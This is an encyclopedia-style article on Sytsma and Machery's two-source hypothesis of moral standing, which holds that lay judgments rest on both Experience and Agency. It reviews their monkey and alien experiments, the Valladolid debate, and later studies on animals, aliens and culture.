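# Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery's "The Two Sources of Moral Standing"

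## The question and the two-source hypothesis

Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery's *The Two Sources of Moral Standing* is an article in experimental philosophy, which applies the survey methods of psychology to philosophical questions. It appeared in September 2012 in a special issue of the *Review of Philosophy and Psychology* on consciousness and moral judgment. The article examines how people without philosophical training decide which beings it is wrong to harm. Sytsma and Machery argue that these people rely on two cues: whether a being can feel pain and pleasure, which they call Experience, and how complex its thought and way of life are, which they call Agency. They were disagreeing with several psychologists and philosophers who had come to hold that people rely almost entirely on Experience.

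### Moral standing and moral responsibility

A being has moral standing when others can wrong it and its interests count for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral standing if its suffering is bad for the animal's own sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. A painting has no moral standing, so someone who slashes it may wrong its owner but not the painting. Philosophers call a being with moral standing a moral patient. Many use "moral status" to mean the same thing as "moral standing", and some allow degrees of it.

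Moral responsibility is different from moral standing. A being is responsible when it makes sense to blame or praise it for what it does, and many moral patients are not responsible for anything. People don't blame a newborn, for example, but they think it wrong to hurt one. In *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, Jordan Theriault and Liane Young (2014) describe people who judge a man insane and stop holding him accountable, but who would not excuse themselves for treating him badly. A responsible being is usually called a "moral agent", which can be confusing here because Sytsma and Machery propose Agency as a reason for treating something as a moral *patient*.

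### Suffering and reason

Sytsma and Machery sort philosophical theories of moral standing into two main traditions. One goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does most for overall well-being. Bentham, writing in 1789, and the contemporary philosopher Peter Singer both base moral standing on the capacity to suffer and to enjoy. Singer argues, in a passage that Mark Phelan and Adam Waytz (2012) quote in *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection*, that a being without this capacity has no interests for others to consider. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, calls this position narrow sentientism and contrasts it with a broad version on which any felt experience is enough, whether or not the being can feel pleasure or pain. Only the broad version gives moral standing to the "Vulcans" that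 the philosopher David Chalmers imagined, who are conscious but feel neither.

The other tradition, Immanuel Kant's, ties moral standing to reason. In *Meriting Concern and Meriting Respect*, Jon Garthoff writes that the capacities that matter on Kant's theory include the ability to recognise reasons as reasons and to think of oneself as existing over a long time. Garthoff adds that the theory is good at explaining why it is wrong to coerce or deceive a person, but it is notoriously bad at explaining what anyone owes to a creature that cannot reason.

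A philosopher can accept both grounds. Jeff Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, mentions the possibility that we have one set of duties to rational beings and another to sentient beings. Andreas Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, separates a morality of humanity from a morality of respect, where respect means deferring to a rational agent's authority over its own life even when it lives imprudently. Mogensen then asks whether some possible beings are protected only by the morality of respect, because they are autonomous but have no welfare. Most real beings don't help answer that question, because the ones that reason also feel. The same difficulty affects the psychological research.

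### Gray, Gray and Wegner's study

The psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner wanted to know whether people see minds along a single scale, from less mind to more. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), they collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 visitors to a website. The surveys covered 13 characters: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities, marking on a five-point scale which of the two had more of it. For example, respondents to the survey on pain judged whether the five-year-old girl was more or less able to feel it than the chimpanzee.

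Gray and colleagues averaged the ratings for each character and ran a factor analysis, a method for reducing many correlated measures to a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions explained nearly all the variation. They named the first Experience. Its eleven capacities include hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage, as well as consciousness, pride and personality. The second, Agency, covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on Agency and low on Experience.

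Gray and colleagues report that Experience accounts for 88% of the variance and Agency for 8%, but these figures don't show that Agency hardly matters to how people see minds. The percentages match the two components before rotation, a routine step that makes factors easier to interpret. At that stage, the first component mostly reflects how much mind of any kind a character has. Gray and colleagues named the factors after rotation, and by the loadings they list for those factors (the correlations between each capacity and each factor), each accounts for about 48% of the variance.

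Other respondents filled in surveys on six personal judgments, two of which made the study important for moral psychology. Respondents judged which character would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, and their answers correlated at 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. They also judged which character it would be more painful for them to harm, and these answers correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. Gray and colleagues concluded that Agency is linked to moral agency and responsibility, and Experience to being a moral patient and so to "rights and privileges". Kurt Gray told the Harvard Gazette, in *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007), that beliefs about abortion, torture and capital punishment rest on how people perceive these dimensions.

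The Experience-only view comes from this division of labour. It is the claim that people protect a being from harm because they think it can feel, while its Agency affects only how far they hold it to account. The view fitted other work of the period. The philosophers Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack had argued in 2006 that recognising suffering already involves feeling some moral pull, and Kurt Gray and Wegner later described moral judgment as a template with two roles, a thinking perpetrator and a feeling victim.

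The 2007 data support the view less firmly than its later use suggests. The other four judgments (which character respondents liked more, would save from destruction, would make happy, and thought more likely to have a soul) all correlated with *both* factors, at between 0.38 and 0.72. Saving a being from destruction is surely close to granting it moral standing. The harm question asked how painful respondents would find it to do the harm, and a person can find it painful to hurt a beloved dog without believing that a stranger's life matters less. The correlations were also calculated across only 13 characters, however many people answered, and with 13 data points a correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Finally, the one character that Gray and colleagues single out as high in Agency and low in Experience is God, whom few people can picture themselves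 harming.

### Two meanings of Agency

Sytsma and Machery kept the terms Experience and Agency but changed what Agency covers, defining it in their abstract as "complexity of cognition and lifestyle". No item in Gray, Gray and Wegner's 2007 survey dealt with lifestyle. According to their *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), the self-control survey covered restraint over "desires, emotions, or impulses", the planning survey covered making plans and working toward a goal, and the morality survey covered telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. These are capacities of an individual, whereas a complex way of life, with its language, customs and laws, belongs to a group, and an observer can see it without knowing whether any member is good at resisting temptation.

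What the definitions share is cognition, and the loadings show how awkward the shared part is.

| Capacity | Loading on Agency | Loading on Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Morality | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Planning | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Communication | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Thought | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Pain | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Self-control and a sense of right and wrong are the items that most clearly define the 2007 Agency factor. A judge would look for the same traits before holding someone responsible, so it is unsurprising that the factor predicts judgments about who deserves punishment. Thought and communication, the items closest to Sytsma and Machery's idea of complex cognition, load almost equally on both factors. The two research teams could therefore both be right, about different kinds of Agency. Self-control might do little to make harming a being seem wrong, while intelligence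 and a developed culture do a good deal.

### What the hypothesis claims

The two-source hypothesis is that lay judgments of moral standing "depend importantly on two independent cues", Experience and Agency. The cues are independent in that each affects people's judgments even when the other is held fixed. For example, if two beings have the same capacity to feel, people will be more reluctant to harm the one whose thought and way of life are more complex. The cues need not have equal weight, and a being need not have both. On the Experience-only view, by contrast, learning that a creature is clever should not make someone more reluctant to harm it if they learn nothing new about its feelings. Real cases seldom show which view is right because people tend to assume that clever creatures also feel, so Sytsma and Machery used invented descriptions of monkeys and aliens. The hypothesis is about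 how people judge moral standing. It doesn't establish which beings really have it, since people could consistently use a cue that they are wrong to use.

Sytsma and Machery also make a bolder claim, that the philosophical divide exists *because* lay thinking has two sources. They think philosophers share the ordinary responses to suffering and to reason, and that each tradition has built a theory on one of them. They are right to say only that their experiments "lend plausibility" to this causal link, since surveys of people living now cannot show which way the influence ran. Centuries of religious teaching about the rational soul, and later of Kantian and utilitarian argument, may have shaped what ordinary people find obvious. The match between lay thinking and theory is also looser on the Kantian side, because recognising reasons as reasons is a much more specific achievement than having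 a complex lifestyle.

In the same journal issue, Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein also traced the disagreement between Kantians and utilitarians to mind perception. As Phelan and Waytz describe their account, every moral judgment involves an intentional agent and a suffering patient, and strict versions of either philosophy fail because nobody can attend to the agent or the patient alone. Gray and Schein thus associate Agency with the wrongdoer, whereas Sytsma and Machery hold that it can also give the victim moral standing.

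### The Valladolid debate

Sytsma and Machery take a historical illustration from sixteenth-century Spain. In April 1550, Charles V halted Spanish conquests in the Americas, and a panel of theologians and officials met in Valladolid to consider whether war against the indigenous peoples was just. The humanist scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda spoke first, for three hours. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, Sepúlveda drew on Aristotle to argue that these peoples were natural slaves, incapable of governing themselves, and wrote that they stood to Spaniards almost "as monkeys to men". The Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas took five days to answer. Theriault and Young, who retell the illustration, report that Las Casas stressed the peoples' languages, rule of law and sophisticated civilisations. Las Casas also defended human sacrifice,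 arguing that it showed religious feeling and did not prove the peoples irrational.

No one doubted that the indigenous peoples could suffer. If knowing whether a being can suffer were enough to decide how to treat it, a dispute over how civilised these peoples were would have been irrelevant.

The case still doesn't fit the illustration neatly. Las Casas did appeal to suffering. In the written replies that Luke Glanville, David Lupher and Maya Feile Tomes (2023) translate in *Contained Herein Is a Debate or Disputation*, he demands to know how many people Sepúlveda would have the soldiers kill, rob and torment, and where he would draw the line. The panel was considering war and rule, and both men agreed that the aim was to spread Christianity. Sepúlveda also compared the indigenous peoples to children, whom adults govern but can also wrong. His argument denied these peoples self-government,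 which is less than denying them all moral standing.

Theriault and Young misreport the outcome of the debate. They write that Las Casas succeeded and that a papal decree against enslavement followed. The decree they quote, Pope Paul III's bull *Sublimis Deus*, dates from 2 June 1537, thirteen years before the debate began. Sepúlveda himself appears to have discussed it with the theologians at the second session, in April 1551. The debate had no clear winner. The judges never issued a joint decision, at least one of them had still not given an opinion by 1556, and both sides claimed victory. The bull also had little force. John-Charles Duffy, who annotated a recent English translation of it, explains that under Spanish pressure Paul revoked the companion document that threatened enslavers with excommunication.

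Theriault and Young take the bull as evidence that the status of the indigenous peoples depended on their rationality. The text gives this reading some support, since Paul condemns treating the peoples as "brute beasts" and calls them true men capable of the Christian faith. But his reasoning starts from their humanity. He argues that God made human beings for eternal life, that nobody can reach it without faith, and that anyone with a human nature must therefore be able to receive the faith. This argument requires only that a people be human, so it doesn't need their laws and cities as evidence.

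## The experiments on monkeys and aliens

A creature can be high or low in Experience and high or low in Agency, so there are four kinds of creature. The Experience-only view and the two-source hypothesis lead to different predictions about how strongly people will object to harming them.

| Kind of being | Experience-only view | Two-source hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| High Experience, high Agency | Strong objection | Strongest objection |
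| High Experience, low Agency | Strong objection | Some objection |
| Low Experience, high Agency | Weak objection | Some objection |
| Low Experience, low Agency | Weak objection | Weakest objection |

The two theories make different predictions about beings that feel equally. If two aliens are equally sensitive to pain, but one writes poetry while the other can barely think, only the two-source hypothesis predicts that people will object more strongly to killing the poet.

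A simple formula expresses the same predictions. Suppose the strength of people's objection to harming a being is *a* + *bE* + *cA*, where *E* is 1 if the being is high in Experience and 0 if it is low, and *A* is defined the same way for Agency. Then *c* is zero on the Experience-only view, *b* is zero if people care only about reason, and both are positive on the two-source hypothesis. The formula assumes that the effects of the two cues add up, which they might not. If either cue were enough for full protection, people would object equally to harming any being with at least one of them, and Agency would matter only for beings low in Experience.

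### The three studies

The designs and results below come from Theriault and Young's summary of three studies from the 2012 article, which gives the direction of each effect but no sample sizes or averages. In each study, participants judged whether it was acceptable for humans to experiment on some creature, and Sytsma and Machery examined how the creature's Agency and Experience affected the answers. Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016) report in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* that Sytsma and Machery treated Agency as higher intelligence, including language, creativity and the capacity for a sophisticated culture with things like music and poetry.

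In the monkey study, participants' objections to lethal experiments depended on the monkeys' Experience and not on their Agency. Theriault and Young call this a replication of Gray, Gray and Wegner's finding that Experience is linked to reluctance to harm.

Sytsma and Machery then used the same design to ask whether it would be acceptable for humans to experiment on a newly discovered alien species. The result reversed. Participants objected more when the aliens had Agency, and the aliens' Experience made no difference.

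The follow-up asked about lethal experiments on a single alien. Agency mattered again, and this time Experience had a small effect too.

Only the single-alien study shows both cues affecting people's judgments in the same case. Alone, the monkey study supports the Experience-only view, and the alien-species study supports the Agency-only view. Together they are strong evidence against the idea that people always use the same cue. But they don't show that people usually weigh both, and the two-source hypothesis doesn't predict when one of the cues will have no effect.

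### Why monkeys and aliens gave different results

One possible reason is that a story can plausibly give an alien more Agency than a monkey. An alien can have a language, a literature and a legal system. A story can make a monkey clever, but most readers would take a monkey with a literature as a joke or as a different kind of animal. If Agency affects people's judgments mainly near the human level, a study of monkeys will miss the effect.

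Participants also come to the monkey study with beliefs about what monkeys feel, and many have heard arguments about animal research, in which suffering is a central issue. Sytsma and Machery cite both sides of that debate, including Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and Carl Cohen's defence of using animals in biomedical research. A question about laboratory monkeys may lead people to think about pain before they weigh anything else in the description. Nobody has a settled opinion about an alien species invented for a survey, so participants have to rely on the description.

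Consent may matter as well. In research on humans, an adult who can understand an experiment has the right to refuse it. An alien with a language could be asked for consent, but even a very intelligent monkey could not. Participants who applied this rule to aliens would object more to experiments on high-Agency aliens and would ignore Agency in monkeys, which is the pattern Sytsma and Machery found. If so, Agency might matter less for other kinds of harm, such as destroying a creature's habitat, where nobody expects to ask permission.

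The contrast could also be weaker than it looks. Suppose Agency raised objections by 0.5 points on a rating scale in one study and by 0.3 in another, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the larger effect would be statistically significant by the usual test. But the two effects differ by only 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.28, so chance could easily produce the difference. To show that people use different cues for monkeys and aliens, researchers would have to test the difference directly, preferably by randomly assigning participants to read about one or the other. Theriault and Young don't report such a test.

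### One alien or a whole species

Theriault and Young suggest that Experience may matter more for individuals than for groups, which would explain why it had an effect only in the single-alien study. They point to work by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, who found that people readily say a company believes something but are reluctant to say it feels anything. For example, it sounds natural to say that the ACME Corporation believes new stores will raise its revenue, but odd to say that it feels depressed. If people don't think of groups as having feelings, a description of a group's feelings might not affect their judgments.

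The finding about companies is disputed. Theriault and Young report that students in Hong Kong were more willing than American students to attribute feelings to groups, so reluctance to do so may be partly cultural. In 2009, Sytsma and Machery also criticised Knobe and Prinz for comparing groups directly with individuals. People might refuse to call a company depressed simply because it can't cry or lie awake as a depressed person does. When people do attribute feelings to a group, they can also care about those feelings. *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too*, an empirical study, concludes that a company's perceived Experience is an important reason why people grant it moral standing.

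The comparison with companies is poor. A company might have no feelings beyond those of its staff, but an experiment on an alien population hurts individual aliens, and a reader can care about their pain without believing in a group mind. The monkey study also seems to count against this explanation, because its questions were about monkeys in the plural and Experience still mattered.

A simpler possibility is that describing a whole species draws attention to its society and away from its members' pain, while a story about one victim makes the pain easier to imagine. Researchers could test this directly by giving every participant the same description of the aliens and varying only whether the experiment kills one alien or many.

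The single-alien study does help with a different problem. People can object to destroying something that has no moral standing, such as a painting, and a civilisation with its own music and poetry might seem worth preserving in the same way. Participants in the alien-species study could have been protecting the culture rather than the aliens. Killing one alien would normally leave its culture intact, yet Agency still made people object more. This makes it more likely that they thought the alien itself would be wronged, although some may have worried that an advanced species would retaliate.

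### Does a complex society suggest feeling?

Defenders of the Experience-only view could reply that participants in the alien studies may have taken the aliens' Agency as evidence of Experience. Music and poetry are among the main ways people express emotion, so a participant who learns that a species writes poems may conclude that it has emotions to express, even if the description gives it little capacity for pain. Agency would then affect participants' judgments only by changing their beliefs about what the aliens can feel.

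Other research makes this plausible. Theriault and Young describe a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which a large triangle appears to chase two smaller shapes. The shapes only moved as if they had goals, but viewers also attributed emotions to them, seeing a bully and a rescue and describing the large triangle as furious. In a study by Adam Waytz and colleagues, participants paid to predict a robot's next action rated it higher on a set of qualities that included emotions as well as intentions. Phelan and Waytz also note that researchers disagree about how separately people process Agency and Experience when making moral judgments.

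This reply could explain the whole result of the alien-species study. If readers inferred feeling from culture, and paid more attention to the culture than to what they read about pain, Agency would seem to matter and Experience would not. The inference should be weakest for aliens with little or no culture. Whether those aliens were described as able to feel should still have affected people's objections, so separate results for low-Agency aliens would be a useful check.

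A better check would be to ask participants how much they think each alien can feel. If Agency still increased their objections among aliens they rated equally able to feel, the reply would fail. Evidence that people can perceive Agency and Experience separately isn't enough to refute the reply. For example, Theriault and Young report a 2011 study in which people with more psychopathic traits saw less Experience in other beings, while people with more autistic traits saw less Agency. Two perceptions can vary separately from person to person even if a description that raises one usually raises the other.

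In a subtler version of the reply, two aliens might be equally sensitive to pain, but the one with complex thoughts can also dread its death or grieve for a friend. It also has more to lose by dying, because death would end its plans. Singer, who bases moral standing on suffering and enjoyment, thinks it worse to kill a being that has desires about its own future. A participant who shared this view would object more to killing the cleverer alien without treating intelligence as a separate source of moral standing. Studies of lethal experiments are more open to this interpretation than studies of painful but harmless procedures would be.

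### How Agency could give a being moral standing

If the Agency effect is real, it needs an explanation. Psychologists have at least a candidate one for why Experience matters. Theriault and Young describe brain-imaging experiments in which a coloured light tells participants that either they or a partner will get a painful shock. Some of the same brain regions, including the anterior insula, are active in both cases. Theriault and Young suggest that people may find others' pain morally compelling because the brain reuses circuits that first evolved to deal with their own pain.

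Sytsma and Machery know of nothing comparable for Agency. Much of the research they review suggests that seeing Agency in something isn't enough to make people care about it. Someone playing chess against a computer treats it as having goals and plans, but if they got bored with it, they wouldn't mind taking it apart and turning it into a toaster.

Their tentative answer is that Agency makes people take a being's own goals seriously. If a rational being complains of mistreatment, others must deal with the complaint or find a good reason not to. Adults feel free to overrule a child who complains about having to eat broccoli, because they consider the child less rational than themselves. Theriault and Young add that people may assume any rational being would want ethical treatment. This answer fits the difference between the monkey and alien studies fairly well, because an alien with a language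 can object in words.

But in the broccoli example, parents who overrule a child about dinner still think it would be terrible to hurt the child. The child has moral standing but lacks authority over certain decisions, and Mogensen's morality of respect concerns the same kind of authority. Theriault and Young have therefore explained why people might defer to a rational being, but not why its wishes count in the first place. Having goals can't be the whole reason, as the chess computer shows.

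Their historical example doesn't help much either. They write that the Spaniards held back out of respect for the indigenous peoples' expressed desire not to be enslaved. But the passage they quote from the papal bull mentions a different desire, to receive the Catholic faith. The Pope wanted that too, and respect for another being's goals is easier to recognise when those goals are inconvenient.

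Theriault and Young also discuss a scene from Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A talking cow, bred to want to be eaten, recommends parts of its own body to the diners, and Arthur Dent, a human, is so disgusted that he asks for a green salad. Theriault and Young think the cow's Agency favours eating it, while its Experience counts against doing so. However, a being can give up a protection without losing its moral standing. Surgeons have to ask for consent because their patients have moral standing, and patients who agree to an operation still have it. Arthur may also doubt that the cow's consent is worth much, because the cow was bred to give it. A version of the alien study in which a rational alien volunteers for the experiment would test Theriault and Young's explanation directly. If they are right, high Agency should increase people's objections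 when the alien refuses and reduce them when it agrees.

### From lay judgments to philosophical traditions

Sytsma and Machery go well beyond these results when they claim that the traditions of Bentham and Kant reflect two sources in lay thinking. The experiments support the part about lay thinking, at least for the kinds of people who took part. They also lend some support to the historical part, since the explanation would fail if people used only one of the cues.

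The proposal leaves it unclear why, if everyone has both responses, Bentham built a theory on one and Kant on the other. The experiments suggest that each philosopher may have generalised from the cases he had in mind. Participants attended to Experience when they thought about monkeys and to Agency when they thought about an alien people. Bentham's question, whether a being can suffer, comes from a passage about the treatment of animals, while Kant was mainly interested in what rational beings owe one another. Historians could test this explanation by checking which examples other writers in each tradition started from.

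In *Two Minds vs Two Philosophies*, Gray and Schein note that philosophers and legal scholars disagree about which mental capacities matter but generally hold that beings with more sophisticated minds deserve greater moral standing. Gray and Schein explain the disagreement between Kantians and utilitarians by the template of agent and patient, which competes with Sytsma and Machery's account. Since both accounts set out to explain this disagreement, its existence can't show which is right.

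The Valladolid debate raises a similar problem. Bayruns García (2023), in *Understanding, Knowledge and the Valladolid Debate*, argues that Las Casas and Sepúlveda disagreed about the moral status of indigenous people because the two men had such different experience of them. Las Casas had lived in the Americas for many years, and Sepúlveda had never been there. The two-source hypothesis could still explain why both thought it mattered how civilised these peoples were. But Bayruns García's argument implies that two people can reach opposite conclusions about moral standing while relying on the same cue, so a historical disagreement isn't by itself evidence of two sources.

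Better historical evidence would come from writers who lived before Kant and Bentham, or outside their influence. Sytsma and Machery cite scholarship on the Stoics and Epicureans, on slavery and on European images of "savages", as well as an American physician's 1826 article on the diseases of enslaved people. These examples are a good start, but passages about suffering and reason are easy to find in a large literature. A convincing study would choose its texts by a fixed rule, count how often writers appeal to each cue, and record appeals to anything else, such as kinship or a shared religion. Letters and early drafts could also show whether particular philosophers started with a reaction to cases or acquired that reaction through their theory.

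Comparisons between cultures would help show whether the cues depend on Western philosophy and religion. The Hong Kong result suggests that American answers may not hold everywhere. A 2026 study, *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, covers six cultures. Finding both cues in societies with little exposure to Kant, Bentham or Christian teaching about the soul would make it unlikely that people had simply learned them from those sources. It would not prove that the cues shaped what Kant and Bentham wrote.

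## Later tests of Agency, Experience and rival factors

### Does Agency raise moral standing?

In the 2012 experiments, Agency mattered for aliens with a developed culture but not for monkeys. This left open whether ordinary animal intelligence makes people reluctant to harm a creature. Piazza and Loughnan (2016), in *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, tested this with an invented species called trablans. The 59 American participants read that scientists on another planet had discovered the trablans, which live in groups and eat plants. Some read that trablans use tools, solve problems and memorise patterns to get food, while the rest read that they often fail to learn even simple rules. In the story, one scientist then suggests hunting and eating the trablans, although the expedition has enough food. The participants voted on the proposal.

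Of the participants who read about intelligent trablans, 93.5% voted against hunting them, compared with 60.7% of those who read about unintelligent ones. Intelligence had the same effect in a follow-up study that varied how badly the expedition needed the food. Real monkeys can do everything the intelligent trablans are described as doing, so Agency can matter even when it is well below the human level. This makes it harder to explain the 2012 monkey result by saying that a story can't give monkeys enough Agency. Most participants also voted to spare the unintelligent trablans, so intelligence increased support for protecting the creatures but wasn't necessary for it.

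Piazza and Loughnan told neither group what trablans can feel. Participants could have assumed that a cleverer species suffers more, in which case the results would be consistent with the Experience-only view. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, came closer to ruling out this explanation. They ran six studies with 2,217 participants on why people put humans before other animals. In one, 250 Americans read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans with either lower or higher mental capacities, and were told that all of them were equally capable of pain and suffering. Participants then imagined two individuals with a lethal disease and enough medicine for one. When both were chimpanzees, 48.0% favoured the one with higher capacities, 0.8% favoured the other, and the rest thought either choice equally right. When both were humans, 32.4% favoured the one with higher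 capacities and 0.4% favoured the other.

If the capacity for pain were all that counted, nobody would have had a reason to prefer the cleverer chimpanzee. But only the individuals with higher capacities could feel grief and guilt, so a defender of the Experience-only view can say that these feelings explain the preference, rather than the language or planning in the same description. The question was also about who should come first in an emergency, and someone could think that both chimpanzees have full moral standing and use intelligence only to break the tie.

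In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) found that participants in the United States and Spain showed a similar preference for individuals with higher cognitive capacities, whether human or monkey. The preference was less robust in children than in adults. This may be because people partly learn to value intelligence, but children may also find descriptions of cognitive capacities harder to use.

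### Intelligence in animals that people eat

Piazza and Loughnan's second study shows that people can easily disregard intelligence. They recruited British participants, excluded those who didn't eat pork, and described an animal to the rest as either smart or dim compared with dogs. The animal was a pig, a trablan or a tapir (a mammal that people eat in parts of Asia and South America), and only the name differed between the three. The information came from an animal welfare group's web page about pigs, so if anything it suited pigs best.

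Participants believed what they read, rating the smart pigs 5.55 out of 7 for intelligence and the smart tapirs 5.62. But intelligence raised the moral standing only of tapirs and trablans, not of pigs. In a third study, people expected that learning about pigs' intelligence would lead to high concern, yet their own concern stayed low after they learned about it.

Piazza and Loughnan conclude that people disregard a fact they would otherwise consider relevant when it would make their own habits look wrong. At other times, people deny the fact itself. Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated an earlier experiment and found evidence that meat-eaters play down the minds of the animals they eat.

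These results favour Sytsma and Machery's use of invented aliens, because participants have no stake in how the aliens are treated. They also make a null result for a familiar animal hard to interpret, since people who benefit from medicines tested on monkeys might have a motive to ignore a monkey's intelligence. But the same motive should have led them to ignore the monkey's pain, and participants in the 2012 study did respond to its pain.

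### Torture and killing

Suffering and death are separate harms, and Agency and Experience might matter differently for each. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, compared torture with painless killing in three studies with 472 participants. In the first, participants compared a person who shoots victims painlessly for fun with one who tortures victims for fun and then lets them go. On a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse), the average answer was 3.00 for animal victims and 4.53 for human victims.

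The second study asked 161 students at the University of Warwick whether torture or killing was worse for 11 animals and 11 kinds of human, and how well each could think and feel. The students judged torture worse for every animal. The results for humans didn't repeat those of the first study. Students judged torture worse for seven of the 11, including a baby, a bus driver and themselves, but did not clearly judge either worse for an accountant, a CEO, a doctor or a teacher. Even so, the more Agency students saw in a victim, the worse they thought killing was relative to torture, while more Experience had the opposite effect.

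Perhaps Agency mainly makes it wrong to kill a being, because death would end its plans, while Experience mainly makes it wrong to cause the being suffering. If so, Sytsma and Machery's 2012 scenarios were unusually likely to show an effect of Agency, because they described lethal experiments. Painful experiments that the aliens survived might have shown little or no effect. Agency would still be a source of moral standing, since a being that can be wronged by being killed is a moral patient, but it would be a narrower source than the hypothesis suggests. Lethality can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the monkey experiments were lethal too.

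The second study also had a weakness, because students placed torture and killing on one scale. An answer near the killing end could mean either that killing seemed especially bad or that torture seemed less bad. In the third study, Myers and colleagues therefore asked some students only about killing and others only about torture. The 163 students compared pairs of victims drawn from a person, an orangutan, a dog, a cow, an octopus, a pigeon and an ant. They judged, for example, which act was worse and which criminal they would rather stop.

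The more Experience students saw in a victim, the more strongly they condemned harming it. Agency had no effect once the analysis took Experience into account. Whether the victim was human affected judgments about killing even after accounting for Experience, but there was little sign that it affected judgments about torture. Being human therefore appeared to explain the extra weight that the theory gave to Agency. However, the study included only one human, who also had the highest Agency rating, so it was poorly suited to separating the effects of Agency and being human. The reported analyses also estimate a single Agency effect for killing and torture combined, which could hide an effect on killing alone.

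### Are the cues independent?

Students' ratings of Agency and Experience correlated at 0.63 in the second of these studies and 0.82 in the third. The two ratings therefore shared about 40% and 67% of their variation (the square of each correlation). Piazza, Landy and Goodwin's *Cruel nature* (2014) also found that people who see an animal as intelligent tend to see it as able to feel.

Such correlations make surveys about real animals a poor way to test the two-source hypothesis, though they don't refute it. Experiments that vary the cues separately are better. The introduction to the *Animal Images Database* reviews research on attitudes to animals and reports that both thinking and feeling increase moral consideration in such experiments.

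The correlation alone can't explain why Agency had no effect in Myers and colleagues' third study. Correlated predictors make each estimate less certain, but the estimate for Agency was −0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, so the true value is unlikely to be much above 0.03. The estimate for Experience in the same analysis was 0.46. The wording of the questions is a more promising explanation. Two of the four Experience questions were about empathy and about complex emotions such as compassion and guilt. An animal needs a fairly sophisticated mind to feel guilt, so students who cared about sophisticated minds could have appeared to care only about feeling.

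Mazor, Risoli and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 652 participants for *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*. They described pairs of alien species that differed in some ability, and asked which of two groups to save from a fire. One group always had ten aliens with the ability. The other began with ten aliens without it, and grew by one for the next participant whenever someone saved the first group, or shrank by one whenever someone did not. The second group's size settles around the number of aliens without the ability that people value as much as ten with it.

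In the second experiment, participants valued ten aliens that could distinguish very similar shades of red as much as about 16 that could not. They valued ten that recognised themselves in a mirror as much as only about 12.6 that didn't, and they placed no extra value on aliens that hid when caught stealing, another common sign of self-awareness. Participants still took both self-recognition and hiding as evidence of consciousness. In all three experiments, signs of self-awareness raised perceived consciousness more than they raised moral status.

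This is awkward for the Kantian side of the two-source hypothesis, because self-awareness is central to Kant's theory. But noticing a fleck of dirt in a mirror is a small part of what Sytsma and Machery mean by Agency, and planning ahead had a larger effect. In the first experiment, participants treated ten aliens that planned for the future as worth about 13.6 that didn't, and ten with more finely tuned likes and dislikes as worth 12 without them. These figures are rough, since only 50 people took part. The second figure also understates the value of feeling, because both species in that comparison had good and bad moods.

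Most of this evidence comes from English-speaking countries. In *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (*Psychological Science*, April 2026), Bastian Jaeger and Maarten Bosten studied 1,255 people aged 18 to 74 in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, recruited through the online platform Toloka. They examined how the moral standing participants attributed to various beings related to the beings' perceived mental capacities, including sentience (the capacity for pleasure and pain) and agency, which they define as the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships. In every country, moral standing was most strongly related to perceived sentience.

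That is good evidence that Experience matters well beyond the West, and it counts against any version of the two-source hypothesis that gives Agency and Experience equal weight. But Sytsma and Machery didn't claim equal weight, and Agency could also matter even if Experience is the strongest predictor. A correlation between beliefs people already hold also doesn't show how they would react if they learned that a creature was cleverer than they had thought.

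### Are two sources enough?

In four studies of attitudes to animals, Piazza and colleagues found that a harmful disposition lowers an animal's moral standing, independently of its intelligence and its capacity to feel. The effect depended on the disposition and not on the animal's ability to act on it, so participants weren't simply making allowance for self-defence. It mainly reflected concern for human welfare. The effect may also help explain why hiding didn't raise the moral standing of Mazor and colleagues' aliens. Both species stole food, but participants may have thought the ones that hid were sneaky.

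The finding makes it harder to separate protection from blame, as the Experience-only view does. Few people would hold a snake responsible for biting someone, yet they seem to grant it less protection because it appears ill-natured. Goodwin (2015) reviews the research in *Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing* and lists three main drivers of moral standing: the capacity to suffer, intelligence or autonomy, and disposition.

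Species membership may be a fourth factor. In another study by Caviola and colleagues, 253 Americans decided whether to save a human or a chimpanzee, with mental capacities ranging from an ordinary animal's to well above a typical human's.

| Who has the higher capacities | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
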